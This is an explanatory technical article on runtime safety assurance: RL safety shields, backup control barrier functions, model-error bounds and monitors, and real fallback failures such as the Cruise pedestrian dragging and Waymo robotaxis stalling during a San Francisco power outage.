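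On eight tasks with moving obstacles, such as reaching a goal inside rotating walls with small gaps, the original shield stepped in an average of about 90 times per episode and the dynamic one about 21 times. In the hardest version of the rotating walls, most runs with the original shield never got past the first wall, because the fallback kept pushing the robot back out. The planner got the robot through, and the learned policy then improved by imitating the planner.

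The planner took 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised code, four times the vehicle's interval between checks. The method also needs a perfect deterministic model.

### Looking ahead in a learned world model

Often nobody has such a model. Latent shielding instead uses a learned world model that, like LeWorldModel, turns camera images into short lists of numbers called latent states. The shield simulates many possible futures using these states and blocks the action if too many break the rule.

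Approximate model-based shielding, which Goodall and Belardinelli introduced in 2023, develops this approach. They built the deep-learning version of RECREG on the same code. At each step, the shield simulates 512 futures, each beginning with the action that the learned policy proposes and continuing with a backup policy trained to avoid violations. The futures are 30 or 50 steps long, and the shield replaces the proposed action if more than 1 per cent of them lead to a violation.

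Some doomed states lead to harm only after more than 50 steps, so the shield can use a second network, a safety critic, to estimate from the last imagined state how much harm will follow. This extends the look-ahead without lengthening the simulation, but it weakens the guarantee. Model predictive shielding ends its simulation in an invariant set, and a proof covers everything after that, whereas the critic provides only an estimate. If its training data lacked a certain kind of doomed state, the critic may rate that state as safe, and bounding the world model's error does not rule this out. Without the critic, the guarantee requires an accurate world model and a look-ahead of at least H*. If the critic is used to shorten the look-ahead, the critic must be accurate too.

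### RECREG

Goodall and Belardinelli worked out how accurate the world model has to be for systems with finitely many states. RECREG trains a task policy to earn rewards and a backup policy to minimise the chance of ever breaking the rule. The shield allows an action if taking it and then following the backup policy keeps the chance of breaking the rule below a limit. Because the backup policy is learned, the set of states it can recover from grows as training improves the policy.

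Goodall and Belardinelli proved that a shield can estimate the risk to within ε′, which must be smaller than the limit, if its model's next-state probabilities are within ε′/H* of the true ones, in total variation distance, for every state and action. The shield must then subtract ε′ from the limit, so a less accurate model allows the policy less risk. To learn a model this accurate, the software has to try every action in every state a number of times proportional to the number of states multiplied by (H*/ε′)², ignoring a logarithmic factor.

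RECREG has three modes. The first uses the true probabilities, the second estimates them by counting what happens, and the third has no model and learns the risk of each action directly. The differences were clearest in a small version of Pacman with 8,124 states, where the agent earns a reward of 1 for eating a piece of food and has to avoid a ghost. The look-ahead was 20 steps, and the target was to avoid the ghost in 99 per cent of episodes.

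| What the shield uses | Episodes without a violation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 99.7% | 0.995 |
| Probabilities estimated from counts | 98.4% | 0.063 |
| Learned risk estimates, no model | 89.4% | 0.912 |

With the true probabilities, the agent was safe and almost always ate the food. With estimated probabilities, it came close to the safety target but ate the food in only about 6 per cent of episodes. Without a model, it usually ate the food but met the ghost ten times as often as allowed. In most of the simpler environments, where the look-ahead was 2 to 12 steps, both learning modes met their targets or came close. Goodall and Belardinelli attributed the failures to larger state spaces, which are harder to explore and estimate. Pacman had both the most states and the longest look-ahead, so the results do not separate the two effects.

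The experiments also used far less data than the theorem assumes. In the Pacman test, ε′ was 0.0005, so (H*/ε′)² is 1.6 billion trials for each action in each state, before multiplying by the number of states. The software with estimated probabilities ran about 250 steps per second, so 1.6 billion steps would take 74 days. The actual runs lasted hours at most. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the cases where the shield met its target. It describes the worst case, and most environments are easier.

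Goodall and Belardinelli tested the deep-learning version on the submarine game, with only the screen image as input. Under the rule about surfacing within 30 steps, the shielded agent committed 86 per cent fewer violations than the same agent without a shield. Under a rule that combined oxygen, enemies and surfacing with a diver on board, the reduction was only 16 per cent. Following this second rule largely coincides with playing well, so the unshielded agent already had an incentive to follow it. The shielded agent earned higher rewards under both rules.

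These results do not guarantee safety. With ε′ = 0.01 and a look-ahead of 30 steps, the theorem would require the image model to be within 0.00033 of the true probabilities at every step. The paper reports violations and rewards, but not this distance. The shield also allowed a 1 per cent risk at each step of a game that can last 27,000 steps.

### What happens when the look-ahead changes

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of the look-ahead directly. Their software is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities. While the agent learns, the software counts transitions, estimates a range for each probability, and computes a new shield every 1,000 episodes, assuming the worst probabilities within those ranges. The shield allows an action if the agent could then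 keep the risk of a violation over the next h steps to at most 5 per cent. If no action meets that limit, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

They tried values of h from 6 to 200 in five simulated environments and repeated each experiment 100 times. The look-ahead made little difference in three of the environments, including an aircraft task that ends after 20 steps, where looking further ahead than that adds no information. It made a large difference in the other two.

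| Look-ahead h | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

At the crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. A shield that looks 75 steps ahead was no better than no shield, while one that looks 100 steps ahead prevented every violation. The danger must lie mostly near the end of the road, because a constant risk that adds up to 40 per cent over 100 steps would pass the 5 per cent limit after about ten steps. Once the agent has taken the dangerous road, the shield cannot help, because all the remaining actions are about equally bad and it therefore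 allows them.

In the gravity environment, the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that may pull it in. Each increase in look-ahead made the agent safer but reduced its reward, so no single look-ahead separates success from failure. At 200 steps, the agent earned almost nothing. Part of this loss comes from the rule itself, because a 5 per cent limit is stricter when it has to cover 200 steps instead of 6.

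Another part comes from the model. Brorholt and colleagues also ran a 100-step shield that used the true probabilities. With it, 4.5 per cent of gravity episodes were unsafe and the agent earned a reward of 19.86. The shield with learned probabilities was about as safe, at 4.0 per cent, but the agent earned only 8.27. Some of the gap in reward may be due to the updates during training, since the agent had to adapt to each new shield. The rest arose because the shield had to use worst-case estimates of the unknown probabilities.

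## How precise must the model of the fallback be?

Short checks remove the need to predict the whole plan, but each check still relies on a prediction of the fallback. Suppose the switch uses a braking rate of 5 m/s² in its predictions, but the wet road allows only 3 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s then takes 67 metres and 6.7 seconds instead of 40 metres and 4 seconds. The fallback starts braking 42 metres from the wall, as designed, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 12 m/s.

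The one-metre margin covers a braking shortfall of only 0.12 m/s², or 2.4 per cent. At 10 m/s, where the stop is shorter, it would cover 0.45 m/s². If the engineers cannot rule out braking as weak as 3 m/s², a sound model has to include it, and the switch must keep 67 metres clear even on a dry road. An imprecise model of the fallback therefore requires a longer clear distance all the time, not only in emergencies.

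### The safe set behind a fallback

Much of the research on this problem uses control barrier functions. Engineers choose a function h that is at least zero in safe states, and a filter limits how fast each command may reduce h. The limit tightens as h approaches zero. For the vehicle, h could be the slack beyond the one-metre margin, allowed to fall each second by at most half its present value. With 30 metres of slack left, h may fall at up to 15 metres per second. If the vehicle held a steady 20 m/s, h would fall at 20 metres per second, so the filter chooses the closest permitted command, which is to brake at 1.25 m/s². The vehicle slows gradually, whereas a Simplex switch would brake later and at full force.

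This works only if the brakes are always strong enough to obey the rule, and for complicated machines it is hard to find a suitable h. Backup control barrier functions, which Gurriet and colleagues introduced in 2018, use a prediction of the fallback instead. Let φ(τ, x) be the state after τ seconds of the fallback, starting from x. Let h be at least zero in allowed states, and let h_b be at least zero in a known invariant set. A state x belongs to the safe set if

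h(φ(τ, x)) ≥ 0 for every τ from 0 to T, and h_b(φ(T, x)) ≥ 0.

For the vehicle, this means not hitting the wall while braking and being at rest after T seconds. *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) proves that one construction of this kind produces a set that contains the original invariant set.

If the model is exact, a longer T enlarges the safe set because the fallback has more time to reach the final set. Engineers can also enlarge the final set. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) enlarges it by computing states from which the system can reach the original invariant set and extending the fallback to cover them. The fallback then starts closer to the final set, so a shorter T may be enough.

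When obstacles move, the filter has to compare each point on the fallback's path with where the obstacles could be at that moment, as *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) notes. A slow fallback therefore requires predicting other traffic further ahead. If worn brakes lengthen the vehicle's stop from 4 seconds to 6.7, the stretch of road that the car in the next lane might occupy by the time the vehicle stops grows from 84 metres to about 190.

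Software can check the predicted path only at separate moments, so it needs a margin to cover the motion between them. If the moments are 0.1 seconds apart, a vehicle at 20 m/s is always within 0.05 seconds of one, so the margin must be about a metre. Spacing them 0.02 seconds apart reduces the margin to 20 centimetres.

### When a longer fallback horizon backfires

Now suppose that an unknown disturbance of size at most ξ acts during the fallback. The true path drifts away from the predicted one, by at most some δ(τ) after τ seconds. In their disturbance-robust method of 2024, van Wijk and colleagues keep the prediction but tighten the conditions:

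h(φ(τ, x)) ≥ L_h·δ(τ) and h_b(φ(T, x)) ≥ L_b·δ(T).

The constants L_h and L_b give the largest possible difference in h and h_b between two states a given distance apart. The predicted path must therefore clear every hazard by as much as the system could have drifted from it by then, and must end well inside the invariant set. Software can compute these tightening terms in advance. Another term accounts for the current disturbance.

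For general systems, van Wijk and colleagues take δ(τ) from the Grönwall inequality, which makes the terms grow exponentially along the fallback. Suppose an unnoticed slope accelerates the vehicle forward by up to 0.05 m/s² and the nearest wall is far away. The table gives the highest speed from which the filter can certify a stop, with L at 1 per second, as in the headwind case.

| Fallback horizon T | No model error | Drift calculated directly | Drift from the Grönwall inequality |
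|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 10 m/s | 9.9 m/s | 9.7 m/s |
| 4 s | 20 m/s | 19.8 m/s | 17.3 m/s |
| 4.6 s | 23 m/s | 22.8 m/s | 18.1 m/s |
| 6 s | 30 m/s | 29.7 m/s | 9.9 m/s |
| 7 s | 35 m/s | 34.7 m/s | none |

With the Grönwall bound, extra braking time helps until T reaches 4.6 seconds. After that, the bound on the drift grows faster than the speed that the brakes can remove. No horizon certifies the vehicle's normal speed of 20 m/s, although the direct calculation shows that the vehicle can stop from that speed in just over four seconds.

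Van Wijk and colleagues describe the same trade-off for a simulated mass that can accelerate or brake at 1 unit and must not cross a line. With a disturbance of up to 0.08, the safe set grew as they raised T from 0.5 to 1.25 seconds, but they note that the set starts to shrink if T becomes too large. By the calculation used in the table, the highest certifiable speed is greatest when T is about 2.5 seconds. Engineers should therefore choose a T long enough for the fallback to finish, but not much longer, unless they have a better bound on the drift.

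### Fallbacks that correct their own errors

A contracting fallback offers such a bound. In van Wijk and colleagues' second example, a spacecraft must not spin faster than 1 rad/s, and the fallback slows the spin at a rate proportional to its speed. If the fallback shrinks errors at a rate of 0.5 per second, a disturbance of 0.1 rad/s² can cause a drift of at most 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 rad/s. The Grönwall inequality gives a bound of about 29 rad/s after ten seconds for the same fallback. In the simulation, the filter with the contraction bound kept the spin within its limit, while a filter that ignored the disturbance let the spin exceed it several times.

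Contraction requires actuators that can more than counteract the disturbance, and this spacecraft's are too weak. They can apply at most 1 newton metre about each axis, which gives an angular acceleration of at most 0.083 rad/s² about the two axes with the most inertia (12 kg m²). A steady disturbance of 0.1 rad/s² about either of those axes would speed up the spin whatever the fallback did. The proof applies only if the fallback can hold the system in the final set against every disturbance within the bound, so strictly speaking it does not cover this example. The simulated disturbance kept changing direction, which may be why the problem did not appear.

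The moving mass has a smaller flaw of the same kind. If it rests exactly on the line, the simulated disturbance pushes it about 0.002 units across before the fallback pulls it back. A slightly smaller final set would fix this.

The vehicle's fallback can also correct itself, by following a planned stopping curve and braking harder whenever it gets ahead of the curve. If it uses the same correction rule as the lane-keeping fallback, it stays within a metre of the curve against a steady push of up to 0.86 m/s², however long the stop takes. A fixed braking command tolerates only 0.12 m/s² over 4.1 seconds. But the corrections need up to 1.1 m/s² of braking in reserve, so the planned stop can use only 3.9 of the available 5 m/s². The engineers can therefore use a cruder model, but the vehicle needs 51 metres to stop instead of 40. On a road that allows only 3 m/s² of braking, even this fallback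 fails, because the tyres cannot deliver the braking it needs.

### Reducing the error during operation

Software can also estimate the disturbance while the system is running, as in the 2025 method of van Wijk and colleagues. Suppose the true disturbance never exceeds D and changes by at most j per second. The error of their estimate after t seconds is then at most

D·e^(−λt) + (j/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)),

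where λ is the speed at which the estimator responds. The first term is the initial ignorance, which fades. The second is the lag behind a changing disturbance, which remains. A faster estimator reduces both, but the formula assumes perfect measurements of the state, and with real sensors a faster estimator also responds more to noise.

When the software simulates a fallback, it holds the estimate constant, so the error can grow by up to j per second. The bound on the drift shrinks as the system gains experience but still grows along each predicted path.

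In the simulation with the moving mass, this filter allowed higher speeds than the one designed for the worst disturbance, and it was still safe. In another simulation, an operator lost contact with a drone, so its motors received no thrust command. The fallback levelled the drone and applied full thrust. The filter kept the drone above its minimum height despite a constant sideways push of 1 m/s² and a varying vertical one. This filter needs more computing, since each prediction for the drone's six state variables involves 78 equations instead of 42.

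An error in the drone's assumed mass is harder to handle than a gust, because its effect depends on the thrust that the filter is about to choose. For this case, Daş and colleagues designed a filter in 2026 that estimates unknown quantities such as mass, drag and inertia, and calculates a guaranteed error limit for each. A command must be safe for every combination of values within those limits.

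They simulated a drone that was about 59 per cent heavier than its model and had to work close to a wall. A filter that relied on the model intervened late and let the drone sink below its minimum height, while the adaptive filter kept it safe. For comparison, if the vehicle weighed 59 per cent more and its brakes applied the same force, its deceleration when braking would fall from 5 to 3.1 m/s², almost as low as on the wet road.

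Estimation does not help much at the start, when the tightening terms are largest. Daş and colleagues warn that the safe set may even be empty then, and suggest a shorter T or narrower initial ranges for the unknown quantities. The error limits also shrink only when the drone's movements provide information about those quantities. Learning lets the filter intervene later, but if the filter finds no permitted command, it can hand control to the fallback, which has to work from the start for every value in the initial ranges.

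### Where does the error bound come from?

All these guarantees assume a bound on the model error but do not provide one. Van Wijk and colleagues suggest computing the bound from simulations or test data.

An assumed bound can be far too small. Llanes, Abate and Coogan, in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs* (2022), flew two 700-gram drones with a controller that sent both to the same point. The fallback moved the drones to a safe separation as if springs connected them. A hundred times per second, the software computed a box containing every state the drones could reach under the fallback over the next second. The filter used these boxes to keep the drones apart.

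The calculation took less than five milliseconds, which is impressive for eight state variables on a small onboard computer. But Llanes and colleagues assumed that unmodelled horizontal accelerations stay below 0.0000005 m/s², which would move a drone by a quarter of a micrometre in one second. The vertical bound allows a twentieth of a millimetre in the same time. A slight draught would exceed both bounds, and they describe no test of them in flight. The experiment is good evidence that the method is fast enough, but the formal guarantee almost certainly did not apply to the real drones.

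### Learning the bound from data

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) learn the model and its uncertainty together, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every prediction a mean and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small in situations similar to the training data and large elsewhere. Engineers still have to supply a simple fallback and an invariant set that the fallback keeps the system inside.

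As in model predictive shielding, the shield simulates one action from the learned policy, followed by up to N steps of the fallback. It lets the policy act only if the state is ε-recoverable, which means that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the system reaches the invariant set within those steps and stays in allowed states until then. According to the theorem, a system that starts in the invariant set stays safe with probability at least one minus the sum of the risks allowed at each step. With a risk of one in 10,000 per step, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 200 steps is 98 per cent.

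Confirming such a small risk by simulation would take about 46,000 random runs per check. The shield instead calculates the mean and spread of the state at each step, which together describe an ellipsoid. It then checks that no ellipsoid touches a harmful state and that the last one lies inside the invariant set. In a timing test with a 100-step fallback, this method took 6.5 seconds, compared with 116 seconds for only 5,000 random runs.

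This calculation also assumes that the system responds smoothly to its state and commands, and that the stated uncertainty covers the model's real errors. The second assumption is another form of the error bound, and it fails while the model has too little data. In the experiments, the shielded system broke safety rules early in training for this reason.

The uncertainty must also stay close to a Gaussian distribution as it spreads along the fallback. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this and found it broadly true, but in the tasks with obstacles the distribution failed the tests at every step from the twelfth to the last, the twentieth. The deviations were small, but a risk of one in 10,000 depends on the far tails of the distribution, where even a small deviation can matter.

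The proof also has a gap, because each ellipsoid may miss the true state with a probability of one in 10,000 but the proof includes this risk only once for the whole fallback. As with Li and Bastani's tube, the risk of leaving at least one ellipsoid can grow with the number of steps. For a 100-step fallback, the bound is about 1 per cent per check, and over 200 checks it guarantees nothing. Goodall and Belardinelli treat N as a compromise between computing time and caution, with no effect on the safety proof. If the proof included the risk at every step, a longer fallback would also require a smaller risk per step.

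The results were much better than this bound. By the end of training, the shield had a perfect safety record in all ten simulated tasks, averaged over five training runs each. The tasks included balancing a pole, driving up a hill and steering around obstacles. In one obstacle task, a learning method that only penalises violations earned a higher reward than the shielded policy (34.2 against 22.9), but it broke the safety rule in every episode.

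The most complicated task was a one-legged hopping robot with 11 state variables. The shield intervened at all 1,000 steps, so the robot stayed upright but the learned policy never controlled it. Goodall and Belardinelli blame the quality of the fallback and the small size of its verified invariant set. A better model of the robot would not have solved this problem.

### Testing the bound during operation

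Software can check for evidence that the error bound is wrong. Such a check follows from van Wijk and colleagues' formulas, though they do not propose it. If the true disturbance is at most D and the estimate is off by at most ē, the estimate cannot exceed D + ē. A larger estimate proves that at least one of these two bounds is wrong.

Suppose that D is 0.08, the disturbance is constant and the estimator responds at a rate of 1 per second. The alarm comes after 0.85 seconds if the true disturbance is 0.2, and after 2.2 seconds if it is 0.1. Smaller violations take longer to detect, but they also use up the safety margin more slowly.

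The estimator that Daş and colleagues use allows a similar test. Its estimate moves from an initial guess towards the true value, so it leaves the assumed range only if the true value is outside that range. But if the true value is 1.5 times as far from the guess as the edge of the range is, the estimate has to cover two-thirds of the distance from the guess to the true value before it leaves the range and triggers an alarm.

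For a probabilistic bound, the monitor can count how often the measured state falls outside the predicted ellipsoid. Five misses in 100 steps would be enough to reject a claimed miss rate of one in 10,000. Confirming that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 steps without a miss.

An alarm is useful only if it comes while the fallback can still save the system under the actual conditions. If a loss of road grip suddenly cuts the maximum braking from 5 to 3 m/s², the vehicle must still be at least 67 metres from the wall when the alarm sounds. A switch that is still set for 5 m/s² may already have let it come within 42 metres. To be safe, the switch would need about 25 metres of extra clearance, plus 20 metres for every second the monitor takes to raise the alarm, so the engineers might as well assume 3 m/s² from the start.

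A monitor is more useful when the error grows slowly. If the available braking falls by at most 0.1 m/s² each second and the alarm comes within two seconds, the vehicle can still stop in 43 metres, three more than on the dry road. The engineers then have to justify a limit on how fast the error can grow, which may be easier than justifying a fixed limit on its size.

A monitor also cannot test parts of the model that the system is not using. A headwind affects the vehicle all the time, so ordinary driving reveals it. But as long as the vehicle brakes gently, its measurements look the same whether the road has enough grip for braking at 3 m/s² or 5 m/s². The difference appears only when the fallback brakes hard, and by then an alarm is too late. The vehicle could measure the grip in advance by braking hard for a moment while the road ahead is clear. Otherwise, the engineers have to assume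 the lowest grip they cannot rule out.

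## What makes a safe state reliably recoverable?

A vehicle that measures the grip of the road in advance guards against one kind of failure, a fallback that is weaker than its model. Fallbacks also fail for reasons that have little to do with the equations of motion. In practice, a switch can rely on a fallback only if five conditions hold:

1. The safe state stays safe for as long as the system may have to remain in it.
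2. The system still has the actuators and the energy to get there.
3. The switch has accurate enough information about the present state.
4. The fault that triggered the fallback has not disabled the fallback too.
5. The surroundings can tolerate the manoeuvre, even if many systems carry it out at once.

### Safe states with and without a deadline

A vehicle parked on a clear, level shoulder is passively safe, because it stays safe even if its computers, sensors and motor all fail. An aircraft circling an airfield is actively safe, because it depends on a working engine, control surfaces and controller.

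Most nuclear reactors need active cooling even after operators stop the chain reaction. Radioactive decay in the fuel produces about 6 per cent of full power at first and roughly half a per cent a day later, which is 15 megawatts for a reactor that generates 3,000 megawatts of heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then cut off the power for cooling, and the fuel in three of them melted.

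An active safe state can look permanent in a proof if the model omits a resource that runs out. Hobbs and colleagues avoid this in an example with two spacecraft by making the remaining fuel part of the state. One spacecraft must keep a minimum distance from the other and must not run out of fuel. Every use of the thrusters burns fuel, so no state that needs constant thrust can be safe forever. They therefore choose final states that the spacecraft can maintain with its thrusters off, such as an elliptical path around the other spacecraft. Similarly, a circling aircraft with 30 minutes of fuel is in a recoverable state only if it can land within 30 minutes.

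Hobbs and colleagues also warn that many invariant sets have no volume, so the slightest disturbance takes the system out of them. On the ellipse, the spacecraft's speed has to match its position exactly. By the standard equations for neighbouring orbits, a speed error of one millimetre per second along the orbit makes the spacecraft drift by about 260 metres a day. A controller can correct the drift only while it works and the spacecraft has fuel, whereas friction holds a parked vehicle in place without either.

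### Enough control and energy to get there

The fallback has to work with whatever the machine has left after a failure. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues used theorem-proving software at NASA to check safety proofs for small uncrewed aircraft. In one example, an unverified controller flies a fixed-wing aircraft inside a circle. When the aircraft leaves the circle, a trusted controller must turn it back before it crosses a larger boundary.

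Suppose the inner circle has a radius of 1 kilometre and the aircraft can turn with a radius of 100 metres. An aircraft flying straight outwards then goes about 105 metres beyond the circle before the turn brings it back. If damage doubles the turning radius, it goes 220 metres beyond, so the engineers must size the outer ring for the widest turn the aircraft may have to make. The monitor also takes time to detect that the aircraft has left the circle, which can add another 30 metres at 30 m/s with one measurement per second.

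Energy can run out when a manoeuvre takes longer than planned. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo robotaxis got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in an online register of incidents. A robotaxi's computers and sensors use electricity even when the vehicle is stationary. If they draw 3 kilowatts and the vehicle reserves 6 kilowatt-hours for the trip to its depot, two hours in a traffic jam will use all of it, however close the depot is.

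### Knowing which situation the system is in

A larger safety margin can absorb a small measurement error, but it may not help if the software misclassifies the situation. In an October 2023 accident in San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi chose the wrong fallback for this reason.

According to a recall document on file at NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise's robotaxis responded to a collision in many cases by pulling over out of traffic, and in others by stopping and staying where they were. The software chose based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Both responses end with a stationary vehicle, but pulling over is safe only if nobody is in front of the vehicle or underneath it.

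On 2 October, a human driver in the next lane hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, and its left front or rear wheel ran over her before it stopped. It then pulled over because its software had classified the collision as a side impact, an explanation Cruise also gives. As it pulled over, it moved forward about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 miles per hour, dragging her underneath.

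The sensors were working. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports the findings of the engineering firm Exponent. The woman had fallen out of view of the lidar, which measures distances with laser light, but a side camera showed her feet and lower legs until the vehicle's final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. It also failed to recognise that the vehicle was already in the lane beside the kerb, according to Fox Business, where there was little to gain by pulling over.

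If a system has two fallbacks and either can be dangerous, choosing between them is a safety-critical decision. A sound way to choose is to list every situation consistent with the measurements and pick a response that is acceptable in all of them. After hitting a pedestrian, the robotaxi would have to stay put unless it could rule out that someone was underneath. This rule would also leave some vehicles standing in traffic after harmless collisions.

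Engineers can set a vehicle's speed limit based on how well it can detect obstacles ahead. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, which adds a simpler, verifiable obstacle detector to a vehicle's neural network. The detector uses geometry to group lidar measurements into objects. At distance x, it is guaranteed to find any obstacle whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm.

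If k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres, the detector is guaranteed to find a 40-centimetre obstacle only within 20 metres. With braking of 5 m/s², one 0.1-second interval between checks and a one-metre margin, the vehicle can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 13 m/s or less. At 20 m/s, it could hit such an obstacle even with perfect brakes and a correct switch. The guarantee holds only if the sensors work and obstacles are stationary or moving away, and it would not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, because the woman was outside the lidar's view.

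### Faults that disable the fallback too

The F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in May 2016 had protections besides Auto GCAS. A cockpit voice warned of the low altitude and then ordered a pull-up, and the pilot's instructor called three times over the radio. These protections needed a conscious pilot, so the loss of consciousness that caused the dive also made them ineffective. Auto GCAS needed only its own measurements and working flight controls.

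It also assumed that someone would soon be able to fly the jet again. The pull-up ends in the air, where an aircraft is only actively safe. If the pilot had stayed unconscious and the jet had begun another dive, the system would have had to repeat the manoeuvre, which it could have done only while fuel remained. The rescue is unusually well documented because the cockpit video became public that September, but we cannot estimate how often the system would fail from one success.

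Software faults can spread in a similar way. Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017) point out in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* that an operating system crash in the original Simplex design can stop the fallback and the switch along with the advanced controller. To recover, they restart the whole computer and reload all its software from read-only memory, quickly enough not to affect the machine it controls.

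In every control cycle, the fallback runs first and sends its command to the actuators' buffer. The advanced controller then computes its own command, and the switch replaces the stored command only if the new one is safe. If the computer crashes after the fallback has finished, a safe command is already in place. A separate hardware timer restarts the computer unless monitoring software keeps resetting the timer, which it does only if the safety-critical tasks have finished on time. If the operating system freezes, the software cannot reset the timer, so the computer restarts.

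The restart needs spare computing time. Abdi and colleagues give an example with three tasks that need 1 unit of time in every 3, 2 in every 8 and 4 in every 22. Together they keep the processor busy about 77 per cent of the time, and without a restart they all meet their deadlines. If the computer restarts just before time 10, it has to begin all three again, including one that was three-quarters finished. That task then misses its deadline at time 22, even if the restart itself takes no time.

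The method also assumes that a fault can stop the trusted software from producing output but never change that output or the sensor readings, and that faults are far enough apart for the fallback to finish. It may never finish if the same input crashes the computer after every restart.

Isolation keeps many software faults from reaching the fallback. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes a single chip divided into two domains. One runs the neural network under Linux, and the other, trusted domain contains the monitor, the fallback and the software for sensing and actuation. A hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on the hardware, controls what each domain can access. It also reserves memory bandwidth for the trusted domain, so a heavily loaded neural network cannot delay the fallback.

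Nesti and colleagues tested this design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and report that the fallback effectively handled the neural networks' unsafe behaviour. One chip is smaller and lighter than two computers and uses less power, but the fallback fails if the chip loses power. Isolating the software does not help if both controllers receive the same false sensor reading.

The safety layer in Perception Simplex ignores all of the neural network's output, including lane markings, so it may brake for an obstacle in another lane. Bansal and colleagues asked which of the network's outputs the safety layer could use without losing its guarantee. They modeled the vehicle's software as a graph whose arrows show how faults spread. The safety layer must not use anything that feeds the network's obstacle detector, because a single fault could then disable both that detector and the safety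 layer's own. It may use lane detection, provided that neither lane detection nor obstacle detection feeds the other. The vehicle then brakes only for obstacles in its own lane and releases the throttle for those in the next one.

The added risk appears when lane detection and obstacle detection both fail. Suppose each fault has a 50 per cent chance of causing unsafe behaviour, and a lane fault has a 50 per cent chance of spreading to the safety layer. By the paper's formulas, the probability of unsafe behaviour is 75 per cent without a safety layer, 50 per cent with an isolated one and 62.5 per cent with one that uses lane information.

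Bansal and colleagues guarantee safety only when obstacle detection fails and lane detection does not. Both might well fail at once, because they can satisfy the condition in the theorem and still share a sensor or an early stage of processing, where a fault could corrupt both. The guarantee is therefore more useful if the two functions have separate inputs.

### Room for the manoeuvre

A fallback that is safe for one machine can be dangerous when two use it. In another example from Slagel and colleagues, a small aircraft meets an intruder head-on and moves sideways to avoid it. Suppose it must move 25 metres sideways, can accelerate at 2 m/s² and takes a measurement every half second. The manoeuvre takes 5 seconds, or 5.5 with the measurement delay. If each aircraft flies at up to 20 m/s, the gap between them can shrink by up to 220 metres in that time. The switch must act while they are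 still at least 245 metres apart.

The proof assumes that the intruder flies straight. If the intruder has the same system and moves to the same side, the two aircraft stay in line and collide. A rule that each aircraft moves to its own right would solve this, since aircraft meeting head-on would then move in opposite directions.

Waymo's robotaxi fleet had a related problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city. Autonomous vehicles are generally programmed to stop when their software cannot decide what to do (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a remote worker for confirmation and wait at the intersection, a fallback that depends on a quick answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced this procedure early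 in its deployment and that it had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights for the first few hours, but at about 5 pm their requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. During the outage, its vehicles made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some because of ordinary congestion, and eventually drove on by themselves after over 96 per cent of them.

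The waiting vehicles were a hazard to other people. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three of them hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, one of them at the substation itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a city dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. Waymo says that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections without incident. The fallback therefore did well if the specification covers only collisions, but badly if it also includes keeping the road clear for an ambulance.

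Waymo had about 70 remote operators for some 3,000 vehicles nationwide, according to KQED. That can be enough when vehicles need help at different times. If each of the 829 vehicles needs one minute of help per hour, at random moments, about 14 need help at any one time. If all 829 need help at once, each operator has about 12 requests to answer, and the last vehicle waits about 12 minutes, even if no vehicles elsewhere in the country need help.

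The power cut could also have disabled the fallback directly. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the cut knocked out mobile networks. Some of Waymo's facilities also lost power. Waymo, however, blames the delays on the number of requests. Some stopped robotaxis also blocked others. A commentary from Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular vehicles first, which is difficult if the software treats each vehicle as independent.

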